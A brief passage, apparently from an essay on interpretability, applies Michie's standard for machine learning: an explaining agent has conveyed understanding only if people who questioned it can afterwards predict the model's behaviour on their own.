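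Michie's standard for machine learning would be useful here too. If people who had questioned the agent could then predict the model's behaviour better on their own, they would have learned something about how it works. If they had to ask the agent every time, they might still get good predictions, but they wouldn't understand the model any better.
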